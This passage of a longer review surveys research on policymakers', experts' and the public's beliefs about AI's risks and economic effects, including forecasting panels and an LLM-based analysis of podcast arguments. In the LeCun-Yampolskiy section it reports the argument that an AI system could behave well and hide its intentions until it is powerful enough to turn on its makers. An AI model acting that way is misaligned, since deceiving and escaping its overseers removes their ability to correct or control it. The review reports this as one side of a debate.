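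The survey's foreword says that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of all 111 respondents. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimate could be slightly below their limit. That leaves around 25 people who clearly thought the risk was higher than society should accept, while 22 thought it was lower.

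The sample probably leans towards concern about AI. The think tank invited 350 people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which tends to attract people who already think the subject matters. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The think tank says that its funders don't determine its conclusions, and the results don't look designed to support that campaign, since most respondents thought extinction very unlikely. Still, the percentages are a poor guide to what American national security officials in general believe.

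Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed answer options also limited what people could say about causes. A respondent could rank misuse first without explaining how it would happen. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

### Does AI help workers or replace them?

Most elected officials, such as mayors, are more likely to hear about AI from people worried about their jobs than to deal with weapons. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares survey answers from 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents on how AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. It uses latent class analysis to find groups who shared a theory about these effects.

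*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026), a related survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found four types of belief among the public. Complementers think AI will make workers better at their jobs, Substituters think it will replace them, Sceptics doubt it will have the promised effects, and the Uncertains don't know.

Latent class analysis assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that the probability of each answer depends on the person's class. In an invented example with two classes of equal size, 80 per cent of Complementers say that AI will make workers more productive, and 70 per cent say that firms will hire more people. Among Substituters, the figures are 30 and 20 per cent. If answers within a class are independent, as the method usually assumes, a Complementer has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent chance of saying both, and a Substituter has a 0.3 × 0.2 =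 6 per cent chance. Someone who says both therefore has a 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90 per cent, chance of being a Complementer. In a real study, the researchers don't know the class sizes or these percentages in advance, so a computer looks for the values that best fit everyone's answers.

The Canadian politicians most often saw technology as complementing workers, while their constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the make-up of the two groups.

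The two groups also differed on policy, with politicians favouring long-term responses and citizens preferring protection against short-term harm. Their causal beliefs could lead to these preferences. For example, the mayor of a town whose largest employer is an insurance office might expect AI to help clerks handle more claims, and so want the council to pay for training. A clerk who expects AI to handle the claims alone would have little use for a course in working alongside it, and would rather have a tax on automation or a rule that slows down redundancies.

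*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of Americans and Canadians, found the same connection. People who saw AI as a threat were more likely to prefer policies that delay job losses to ones that help workers adapt. Magistro adds that Substituters were more likely to favour restrictions on immigration, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. The immigration result suggests that people's beliefs about AI may be part of a wider view of what threatens their jobs.

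These classes are weaker evidence of separate camps than they seem. Latent class analysis divides people into as many classes as the researcher asks for, and can do so even when beliefs vary smoothly from hopeful to fearful. Researchers use measures of fit to choose the number, but a good fit doesn't prove that the groups exist outside the data. In Ireland, a study using a different method found no stable groups in people's beliefs about climate policy. The North American classes do predict policy preferences, which is some evidence for them, but a simple scale of optimism about AI might predict those preferences too.

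The connection also doesn't show whether the belief or the view on regulation came first. Someone who already dislikes regulation may find it convenient to believe that AI helps workers. But the Canadian politicians were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits in communities where earlier automation had a large effect, which suggests that experience affects beliefs. They may have learned from watching what happened to local jobs, or they may have been listening to voters who lost their jobs.

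Local officials in the United States seemed gloomier about jobs. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected county, municipal and township officials, 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across both surveys, 48 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community by 2050, and 17 per cent expected it to increase the number. This needn't contradict the Canadian result, because a question about whether AI helps or replaces workers can hide the belief that it does both. If AI lets one clerk do the work of three, for example, it helps the clerk who stays and replaces the other two.

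### Shared worries and different remedies

Hatz and colleagues asked officials the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83 per cent), misinformation (69 per cent) and political polarisation (59 per cent) by 2050, though 62 per cent expected it to benefit innovation. Between the two surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent, and support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent.

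ChatGPT may have caused some of this change, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events in the same period. Many officials also had little reason to think the subject through. Only 30 per cent thought they would probably have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make them.

Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, yet Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate. This makes it hard to predict an official's policies from a causal map of AI's effects alone. Two officials can both believe that AI will cause misinformation, but one thinks a law would reduce it and the other thinks the law would mainly burden honest companies. They disagree about the effects of regulation, which a map of only AI's effects would leave out. They might also agree about what the law would do but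 weigh freedom and safety differently.

There is weak evidence for the first explanation in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), who ran the survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to say that regulating AI would stifle innovation, though the difference could have been due to chance. Most members of both parties, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans, called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern when the alternative was to say that they would not be too difficult to address.

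The parties agreed less about specific uses. For each use, the table shows the share of legislators who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Police work | 51% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |

The small differences between the parties are weak evidence because the sample includes only about 43 Democrats. The large differences concern the police and the armed forces, which the parties argued about long before AI. Legislators seem to have applied their existing beliefs about those institutions to AI.

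The debates that Jacobson and colleagues studied show that a bill's prospects can depend on which cause of harm it names. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial argued that the software could produce racial bias. Opponents denied this or called it a theoretical problem, and a representative of defence lawyers said that the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The supporters then changed their argument to secrecy, saying that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. They dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

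The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was an important supporter of the bill. Those companies would lose business if the software led judges to release more people without bail. The coalition's director gave a causal argument about secrecy, which may have been sincere, but the group would have had a financial reason to support the bill even without that argument. A coder who mapped only the testimony would miss that reason.

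Jacobson and colleagues think that cooperation between Republicans and Democrats is getting harder. In Illinois in 2019, legislators from both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, but a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support after six academics spoke or submitted evidence in its favour.

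This evidence of growing partisanship comes from a few bills and later events in national politics. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators only once, so their survey can't show a trend. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials twice and found the parties moving closer together. In 2022, 75 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans wanted regulation, a gap of 32 points. A year later, 84 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans did, a gap of 16 points.

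Both findings could be right. People can easily agree that AI needs regulation when nobody has said what the regulation would require. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement arose this way. Democrats may have accepted a weak law as a first step towards a stronger one, while Republicans may have accepted it to avoid a stronger one. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

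### Rivalry with China

Members of the US Congress often include China in their causal stories about AI. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 LessWrong post, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for every member's public statements on AI. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about risks to humanity as a whole, and how much they focused on competition with China.

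The China score ran from 0 to 100. A member who didn't mention China, or didn't think it relevant, scored 0. One who cited China among other concerns scored 50. To score 100, a member had to treat relations with China as the only reason for their position and describe an AI race as a serious concern. The author averaged the scores the model might have given, weighting each by its probability. For example, if the model gave a 60 per cent probability to a score of 90 and 40 per cent to a score of 30, the member received 66.

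Most members whose statements could be scored brought up China when discussing AI, and the most conservative were more likely to focus only on China. Only about 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. Seven of them, six Republicans and a Democrat, were listed as mostly or only concerned about losing a race to China. The parties did not clearly differ on whether members took AGI seriously, though most of those with the strongest concern about risks to humanity were Democrats.

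The post leaves out 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, because the search found no substantial quotes from them. The author checked some of the quotes and scores and found them reasonable but noisy. A commenter who works in policy warned that a politician can sincerely express concern about a risk and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

A bigger problem for studying causal beliefs is that the China score doesn't record what a member thinks China would cause. For example, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, showed a House hearing a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, according to a transcript from the US Congress (2025). He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He could have meant that China would use AGI to do this, or that AGI itself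 would do it. An American lead would help against the first danger, but not against a system that its American makers couldn't control.

Another of his remarks suggests that he feared both. At the same hearing, he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", as the newsletter Transformer reported in *Washington is waking up to AGI*. By contrast, Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, said that if the United States falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

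Their positions can be drawn as two paths from the same policy. If the United States slows down its AI companies, they have more time to test their systems, which makes a loss of control less likely. But slowing down may also let China take the lead, which makes Chinese domination more likely. The paths have opposite signs, as on the invented minister's map of published model weights, so a legislator who accepts both has to judge which is stronger. Mace's remark suggests she thinks the second matters far more.

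A third path to harm is war. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54 per cent of respondents thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 per cent thought it would lower it. Most of those who chose "other" said it would depend on factors such as how the countries use AI and which is ahead. Slowing American AI development could make war less likely if China slowed down too, or more likely if China took the chance to pull ahead. The American officials in these studies are therefore relying partly on how they expect China's leaders to respond, and none of the studies included those leaders.

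## Do researchers and policymakers answer the same questions differently?

Surveys rarely ask researchers and officials the same questions. The national security survey asked how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years, while AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment. Any gap between the answers could come entirely from differences in the questions. A fair comparison has to ask several groups the same question in the same words. A few recent studies do this with AI researchers and people who work on AI policy, although very few of the policy people hold public office.

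### Four professions on one panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the largest such panel repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published that November, reports the results of the first three surveys. The panel's 339 experts are computer scientists who study AI, economists, people who work in the AI industry, and policy professionals. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most questions have a rule for deciding later who was right, and accurate forecasters earn more. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

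The four professions gave very similar forecasts. The institute compared each pair of professions on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance would produce about 20 if the professions held identical views. The comparisons could have missed small differences in groups of this size. But the result counts against the common idea that economists doubt AI progress while people in the industry expect too much of it.

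The experts still disagreed a great deal. They were asked how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered. The quarter with the highest forecasts expected more than half, and the quarter with the lowest expected less than a tenth.

Murphy and colleagues separated this kind of disagreement from uncertainty. If one economist expects AI to assist with 10 to 20 per cent of working hours by 2030 and another expects 30 to 40 per cent, the width of each range reflects that economist's own uncertainty, and the distance between the ranges reflects their disagreement. Across all questions that let experts give a range, individuals' own uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the total variation and disagreement between individuals for 51 per cent. Since the professions hardly differed on average, most of that disagreement must have been between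 people in the same profession.

This is weak evidence about policymakers. Murphy and colleagues wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult, so they recruited the policy group mainly from researchers at institutions that lead the discussion of AI policy. The best-represented employers include Brookings and RAND, two large American think tanks. The panel's answers therefore give a fair idea of the advice an official might hear, but the official may ignore that advice or never hear it.

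The first surveys also dealt mostly with what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the panel has since revised some of its answers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey about the dangers of AI, held in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

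Forecasters also estimated the chance of a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. The national security respondents split evenly on a similar question about warning signs. The same crux may divide both groups, but the questions differ too much to be sure. The institute's summary also doesn't separate the policy professionals from the other experts.

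### Is the disagreement about AI or about its effects?

Two people with different forecasts for economic growth might disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what very capable AI would do to the economy. For example, two economists, Carla and Dev, might both expect the economy to grow by 2 per cent a year unless AI progress is rapid, and both give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. If Carla thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 3 per cent and Dev thinks it would raise it to 8, their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3.2 per cent.

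Carla and Dev could have reached the same two forecasts by disagreeing only about how likely rapid AI progress is. If they both thought that rapid progress would raise growth to 7 per cent, but Carla gave it a 4 per cent chance and Dev a 24 per cent chance, their forecasts would again be 2.2 and 3.2 per cent. Evidence about AI's abilities could bring their forecasts closer in this case, but would do little in the first one.

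Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey, which took eight hours on average, described three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. The moderate scenario falls in between. Participants estimated how likely each scenario was, and forecast the economy both overall and assuming each scenario had happened.

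On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance. Karger and colleagues then split the variation in their forecasts using the law of total variance:

Var(*Y*) = E[ Var(*Y* | *S*) ] + Var( E[*Y* | *S*] )

*Y* is the outcome, such as growth, and *S* is the scenario. The first term is the average variance that remains once we know which scenario has happened. The second is the variance from differences between the scenarios' average outcomes. Karger and colleagues split each term into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them, which gives four parts, shown here for two of the economists' forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

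| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individuals' uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation in the growth forecasts comes from uncertainty. Only 16.4 per cent comes from disagreement, nearly all of it about what happens within a scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, much less about how fast it will arrive. Cunningham (2025) had earlier concluded the opposite.

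The scenarios contribute little to the variance because these economists' answers imply that growth would be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. With a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress, the difference between scenarios adds about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 to a total variance of 2.2, or roughly 5 per cent. If the economists gave rapid progress a 50 per cent chance and changed nothing else, this share would rise only to about 8 per cent. Beliefs about the pace of AI would matter much more among people who expect rapid progress to raise growth to 20 per cent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out people with the most extreme expectations.

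The method also counts some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. Two people who both imagine the rapid scenario might picture systems with different abilities. Karger and colleagues also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only overall and for the rapid scenario. An economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress therefore appear to disagree about the economy. Combining the scenarios probably explains only a small part of the result. The economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0 per cent for the slow scenario and 2.6 per cent for the moderate one. Even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and half were certain of moderate progress, that gap would produce only about a quarter of the disagreement within scenarios.

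Another comparison supports the conclusion. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger's respondents did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were much the same.

The AI experts and economists differed more in their conditional forecasts than in their overall ones. For most results, Karger and colleagues merged the industry and policy professionals into one group of "AI experts". This group's median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.0 per cent, close to the economists' 2.5. Assuming rapid AI progress, the AI experts expected 5.3 per cent and the economists 3.5. Most of this gap would not have been visible from the overall forecasts alone. A conditional forecast isn't quite a causal belief, because a world with rapid AI progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as more investment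 or looser regulation.

The merger also hides any disagreement between the industry and policy professionals, because it averages their answers together. Most of the policy professionals came from American think tanks and research institutions, and some came from government-affiliated bodies. Only 3 per cent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

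Karger and colleagues also asked which policies the United States should adopt. The table shows the share of each group in favour.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers who lose jobs to automation | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
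| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Economists, AI experts and the public agree about retraining but disagree strongly about guaranteed jobs. The public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, and AI experts were more than twice as likely. Yet the public's economic forecasts differed only modestly from those of economists.

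Each participant also predicted what the policies would do to growth and labour force participation, and the economists' predictions often don't match their preferences. The economists thought a job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy, but very few wanted one. They thought better unemployment insurance would affect neither growth nor participation, but most supported it. Some valued it as a way to keep society stable. Others may have been thinking of its effect on poverty, which the survey didn't ask about, or may have considered it fair. A causal map that covered only growth and employment would leave out the reasons for these preferences.

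### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025, in which participants could revise their ratings after seeing the spread of everyone's earlier answers and anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and participants rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was within five years.

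The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally serious harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming that organisations and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing such harm by 2030. The highest estimate, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. With practical, cost-effective precautions, it fell to about 12 per cent. The estimate for competition between developers or states fell from about 17 to 7 per cent with the same precautions.

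This panel seems much more worried than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16 per cent for AI of any kind by 2031, less than the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi participants were specialists in AI risk rating their own subjects, which may have made them more concerned. But their definition of catastrophe also included harms to rights and democracy, and Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few very worried people can raise, while the institute reported medians. Because the panels did not answer the same question, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from differences between the experts themselves.

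Policymakers took part in the Delphi study. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, mentions participants from national governments, and 12 of the experts who named their type of employer worked in government. But Saeri and colleagues report the ratings only for the panel as a whole. Splitting the ratings by profession wouldn't help much, because the average expert claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks, which would leave about four government raters for a typical risk.

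The main results also don't show how far participants changed their answers between rounds, only how much they agreed at the end. For ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent matched the median exactly. (An appendix gives the second figure as 50 per cent.) Participants reached consensus on 81 per cent of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

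Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. But the pattern partly follows from how medians work. If the median is the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be at the top, so the item is already close to meeting the second condition. A median in the middle of the scale doesn't require half of the answers to be there.

After three rounds, participants still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. They also prioritised different risks. Each expert chose up to three that worried them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

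Saeri and colleagues think the remaining disagreements about who is exposed to a risk are mostly factual, so better evidence could settle them, while those about who should be responsible are mostly about values. For example, people disagree about whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do, and more data about those systems would not resolve that disagreement.

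### Does "AI" mean the same thing to both groups?

People can interpret an identically worded question differently. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared how AI researchers and policy documents defined AI before chatbots became popular. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while the documents more often compared systems with human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues warned that definitions based on human comparisons fit hypothetical future systems better than most systems already in use, and could lead regulators to neglect existing systems.

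That finding is now mainly of historical interest. It compared people with documents, which are often revised by many people and reviewed by lawyers, and officials have since had years to use AI themselves. But the problem remains for any survey that asks both groups about "AI" without defining it. An official might picture a chatbot that drafts letters while a researcher pictures an agent that works alone for days. They could then disagree about how dangerous "AI" is even if they would agree about the danger of each system.

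Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) avoided some of this in *Misalignments in AI Perception* by asking about specific situations. They gave 119 academic AI experts and about 1,100 members of the public the same 71 statements about what AI might do in areas such as health care, work and war. Both groups rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. The experts generally thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

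Brauner and colleagues also used the separate ratings to estimate how people combined them into an overall judgment. The public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. The two groups therefore differed both in what they expected and in how much weight they gave the risks. The same design would work well with officials in place of the public, but it would still show only what people think of each development, not how they think one development leads to another.

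### What a matched study would need

No one appears to have published full causal maps for matched samples of AI researchers and officials. Among studies of officials, the Canadian comparison of local politicians with their constituents comes closest, but it covered only AI's economic effects and included no AI researchers.

To fill this gap, a team would need to recruit officials with real authority over AI, or staff who advise them, and match each one with a similar researcher. For example, an American official who works on biological weapons could be paired with an American of similar age and seniority who studies AI and biology. Without this matching, a difference that seems to come from profession might come from nationality or subject. Think-tank researchers should form a third group, because nobody knows how well they stand in for officials and this would test it directly.

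The team would then hold open interviews with about 20 people from each group and pool the factors they mention into one list. The list should include policies as well as dangers, because American legislators with similar fears about AI can disagree about what a law would do. Each factor needs a plain description that all three groups have tested, and each outcome needs a threshold and a date.

For the main survey, the team could ask about one arrow at a time, as the Irish study of climate policy did. Eight factors allow 56 arrows, which would take about 14 minutes at 15 seconds each. Participants could then check their own maps, estimate how likely the worst outcome is, and pick the arrow that would change that estimate most if they were wrong about it. Separate questions, like Brauner's, would measure how they weigh risks against benefits. The team could ask some participants again a month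 later to see whether their answers reflected settled beliefs or were made up on the spot.

Recruiting enough officials is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose 60 per cent of researchers and 40 per cent of officials believe that publishing a model's weights makes deadly incidents more likely. A study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. But with 56 arrows to compare, about three would appear to differ by chance at the usual statistical threshold. A threshold strict enough to guard against this would require about 200 people in each group. If officials responded at the same rate as the American state legislators surveyed in late 2021, the team would have to invite more than 11,000. Recruiting through a legislature's research service or a training course for civil servants would probably work better, though it would favour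 officials who are already interested in AI.

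## Where do opposing experts part ways in their recorded arguments?

Researchers can get around the recruitment problem by using recordings, because many prominent people have already explained their views on AI in public, often at length. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract such explanations from the Lex Fridman Podcast, where Fridman, an AI researcher, usually talks to each guest for two or three hours. They posted a first version of the study, covering 463 episodes, in December 2025 and a revised version, covering 493, in September 2026.

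Koçak and colleagues wanted to find the first belief on which optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They wanted to record not only the causal statements in people's arguments, as Axelrod's coders had, but also the facts, forecasts, definitions and values.

### From an interview to a list of premises

One model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the first version, checked both summaries against the transcript and wrote a final one. In the later steps, two models again worked separately, and a third chose between their answers or combined them.

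The models extracted the guest's conclusions and supporting premises from each summary, and classified each premise as one of five types. The examples below come from interviews with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI will probably be catastrophic.

| Type | What the speaker asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Users can trick today's AI systems into breaking their rules (Yampolskiy) |
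| Forecast | Something will happen | Human-level AI will arrive through gradual progress (LeCun) |
| Causal | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | Gradual progress gives people time to develop safeguards (LeCun, unstated) |
| Definitional | A term has a certain meaning | "Existential risk" means the destruction of humanity (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | The destruction of humanity is bad (Yampolskiy, unstated) |

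The models recovered unstated premises by treating each guest as trying to be coherent and adding whatever else had to be true for the stated premises to support the conclusion. LeCun, for example, said that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements, and expected the same of AI. His conclusion follows only if safety in AI develops as it has in other complex technologies, so the models added that premise, with a confidence of 75 out of 100 that it belonged in his argument.

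In the first version, 96 per cent of the arguments had at least one unstated premise. Guests stated nearly all of their factual premises, but left out about half of the causal ones and more than 90 per cent of the evaluative ones. Much of the evidence about causes and nearly all of the evidence about values therefore came from the models.

### How the models found the root of a disagreement

The models labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral and sorted them by topic. Within each topic, they compared pairs of arguments, one optimistic and one pessimistic. A pair counted as a disagreement if the two conclusions couldn't both be true, or if the premises behind them conflicted about the same issue. A pair didn't count if the guests were talking about different things. For example, if one guest says AI will create more jobs than it destroys and another says that people who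 lose their jobs will lose their sense of purpose, both could be right.

In the revised version, 81 per cent of the pairs on existential risk passed this test (7,477 of 9,182). Only 35 per cent passed on jobs, and 25 per cent on AI's effects on human relationships. Most of the optimists and pessimists on these last two topics had different effects of AI in mind, so they weren't contradicting each other.

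Pairs of arguments about existential risk conflicted in 2.6 places on average. The models then labeled which of these conflicts depended on others. Suppose one guest thinks AI will improve gradually, giving people time to add safeguards, and another expects a sudden jump that leaves no time. They disagree about the time available only because they disagree about the speed, so speed is the root disagreement. If they also disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, that is a second root, because learning how fast AI improves wouldn't settle it.

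A root disagreement isn't necessarily a crux, since a guest may have other reasons for the same conclusion. Debaters also give reasons that have little to do with the question. *Munk AI debate*, a LessWrong post about another recorded debate that included LeCun, complains that all four speakers argued vaguely about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, though the motion was about whether AI is an existential threat. The post points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor that would hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. A model that compared those speakers could well pick their forecasts as the root disagreement, even if better forecasts wouldn't change anyone's vote.

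### LeCun and Yampolskiy

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun says that nobody will discover a secret and switch on a superintelligence. He expects engineers to first build systems about as clever as a cat, then improve them step by step while learning how to add guardrails. Many groups will do this at once, he argues, so if one system goes rogue, people can use well-behaved systems against it.

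He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He argues that chimpanzees and wolves have that desire because they are social animals, but that orangutans, which are almost as smart as people, don't. He accepts that guardrails will sometimes fail in unexpected ways, and expects engineers to correct them. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting them slightly wrong would kill everyone.

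Yampolskiy, interviewed three months later, begins Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* by saying he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create general superintelligence. In the argument the models extracted, he says nobody designs modern AI directly, because its abilities emerge from a training process that people understand poorly. He says no test can rule out a system that behaves well until it has power and then turns on its makers. Attackers need to find only one weakness, and a single failure could be fatal for humanity. He thinks the world would need to pause AI development until someone can prove a system safe, but doesn't believe it will, given global incentives to continue and easy access to computing power.

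In the revised study, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how gradually AI's abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Their answers to the two questions often go together, because gradual progress makes early failures more likely to be small. But someone could accept LeCun's view that progress will be gradual and still reach Yampolskiy's conclusion. A system that improves slowly could hide its intentions while it is weak, so that its first serious failure comes when it is too powerful to stop. Evidence of gradual progress would therefore settle less of their disagreement than it seems to. Carlsmith and Soares had much the same disagreement over whether small failures would come first.

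The transcript also contains an agreement that the extracted argument leaves out, at least in the first version. LeCun tells Fridman that people who call large language models uncontrollable are right. He is optimistic because he expects engineers to build a different kind of system, one that chooses its actions by pursuing a set objective with guardrails written into it. The models that extracted the argument reduced all of this to the premise that design can control AI's behaviour. Yampolskiy's evidence includes the unintended behaviour of current systems, which LeCun could accept without changing his mind. The two might do better to debate whether LeCun's alternative would work, and whether companies will build it before language models become dangerous.

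In the first version, the models also placed the root of the disagreement somewhere else, at whether anyone can control advanced AI at all. This explains little because it nearly restates the two men's conclusions. The models classified the disagreement as factual, although it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

Both men appear to treat human extinction as unacceptable, but this is an inference, because neither argument in the revised study contains an evaluative premise. In the first version, the models added five unstated evaluative premises to Yampolskiy's argument, including that the destruction of humanity is bad, and none to LeCun's. LeCun would very likely agree with that premise. But he thinks the doom scenarios are false, so he has no need to say how large a risk of extinction he would accept in return for AI's benefits. The two men might disagree about that, but we couldn't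 tell from these arguments.

### Causes and forecasts matter more than facts

The table shows the share of root disagreements that fell into each type in the revised version. The figures in brackets are the expected shares if every premise were equally likely to be a root. For example, if four of the ten premises in a pair of arguments are factual, the expected share of factual roots for that pair is 40 per cent.

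| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On all three topics, guests relied on factual premises more than any other type, but their opponents seldom disputed these premises. They disagreed more about what would follow from the facts. If this is right, giving both sides the same briefing on what AI can do today would reduce their disagreement only a little.

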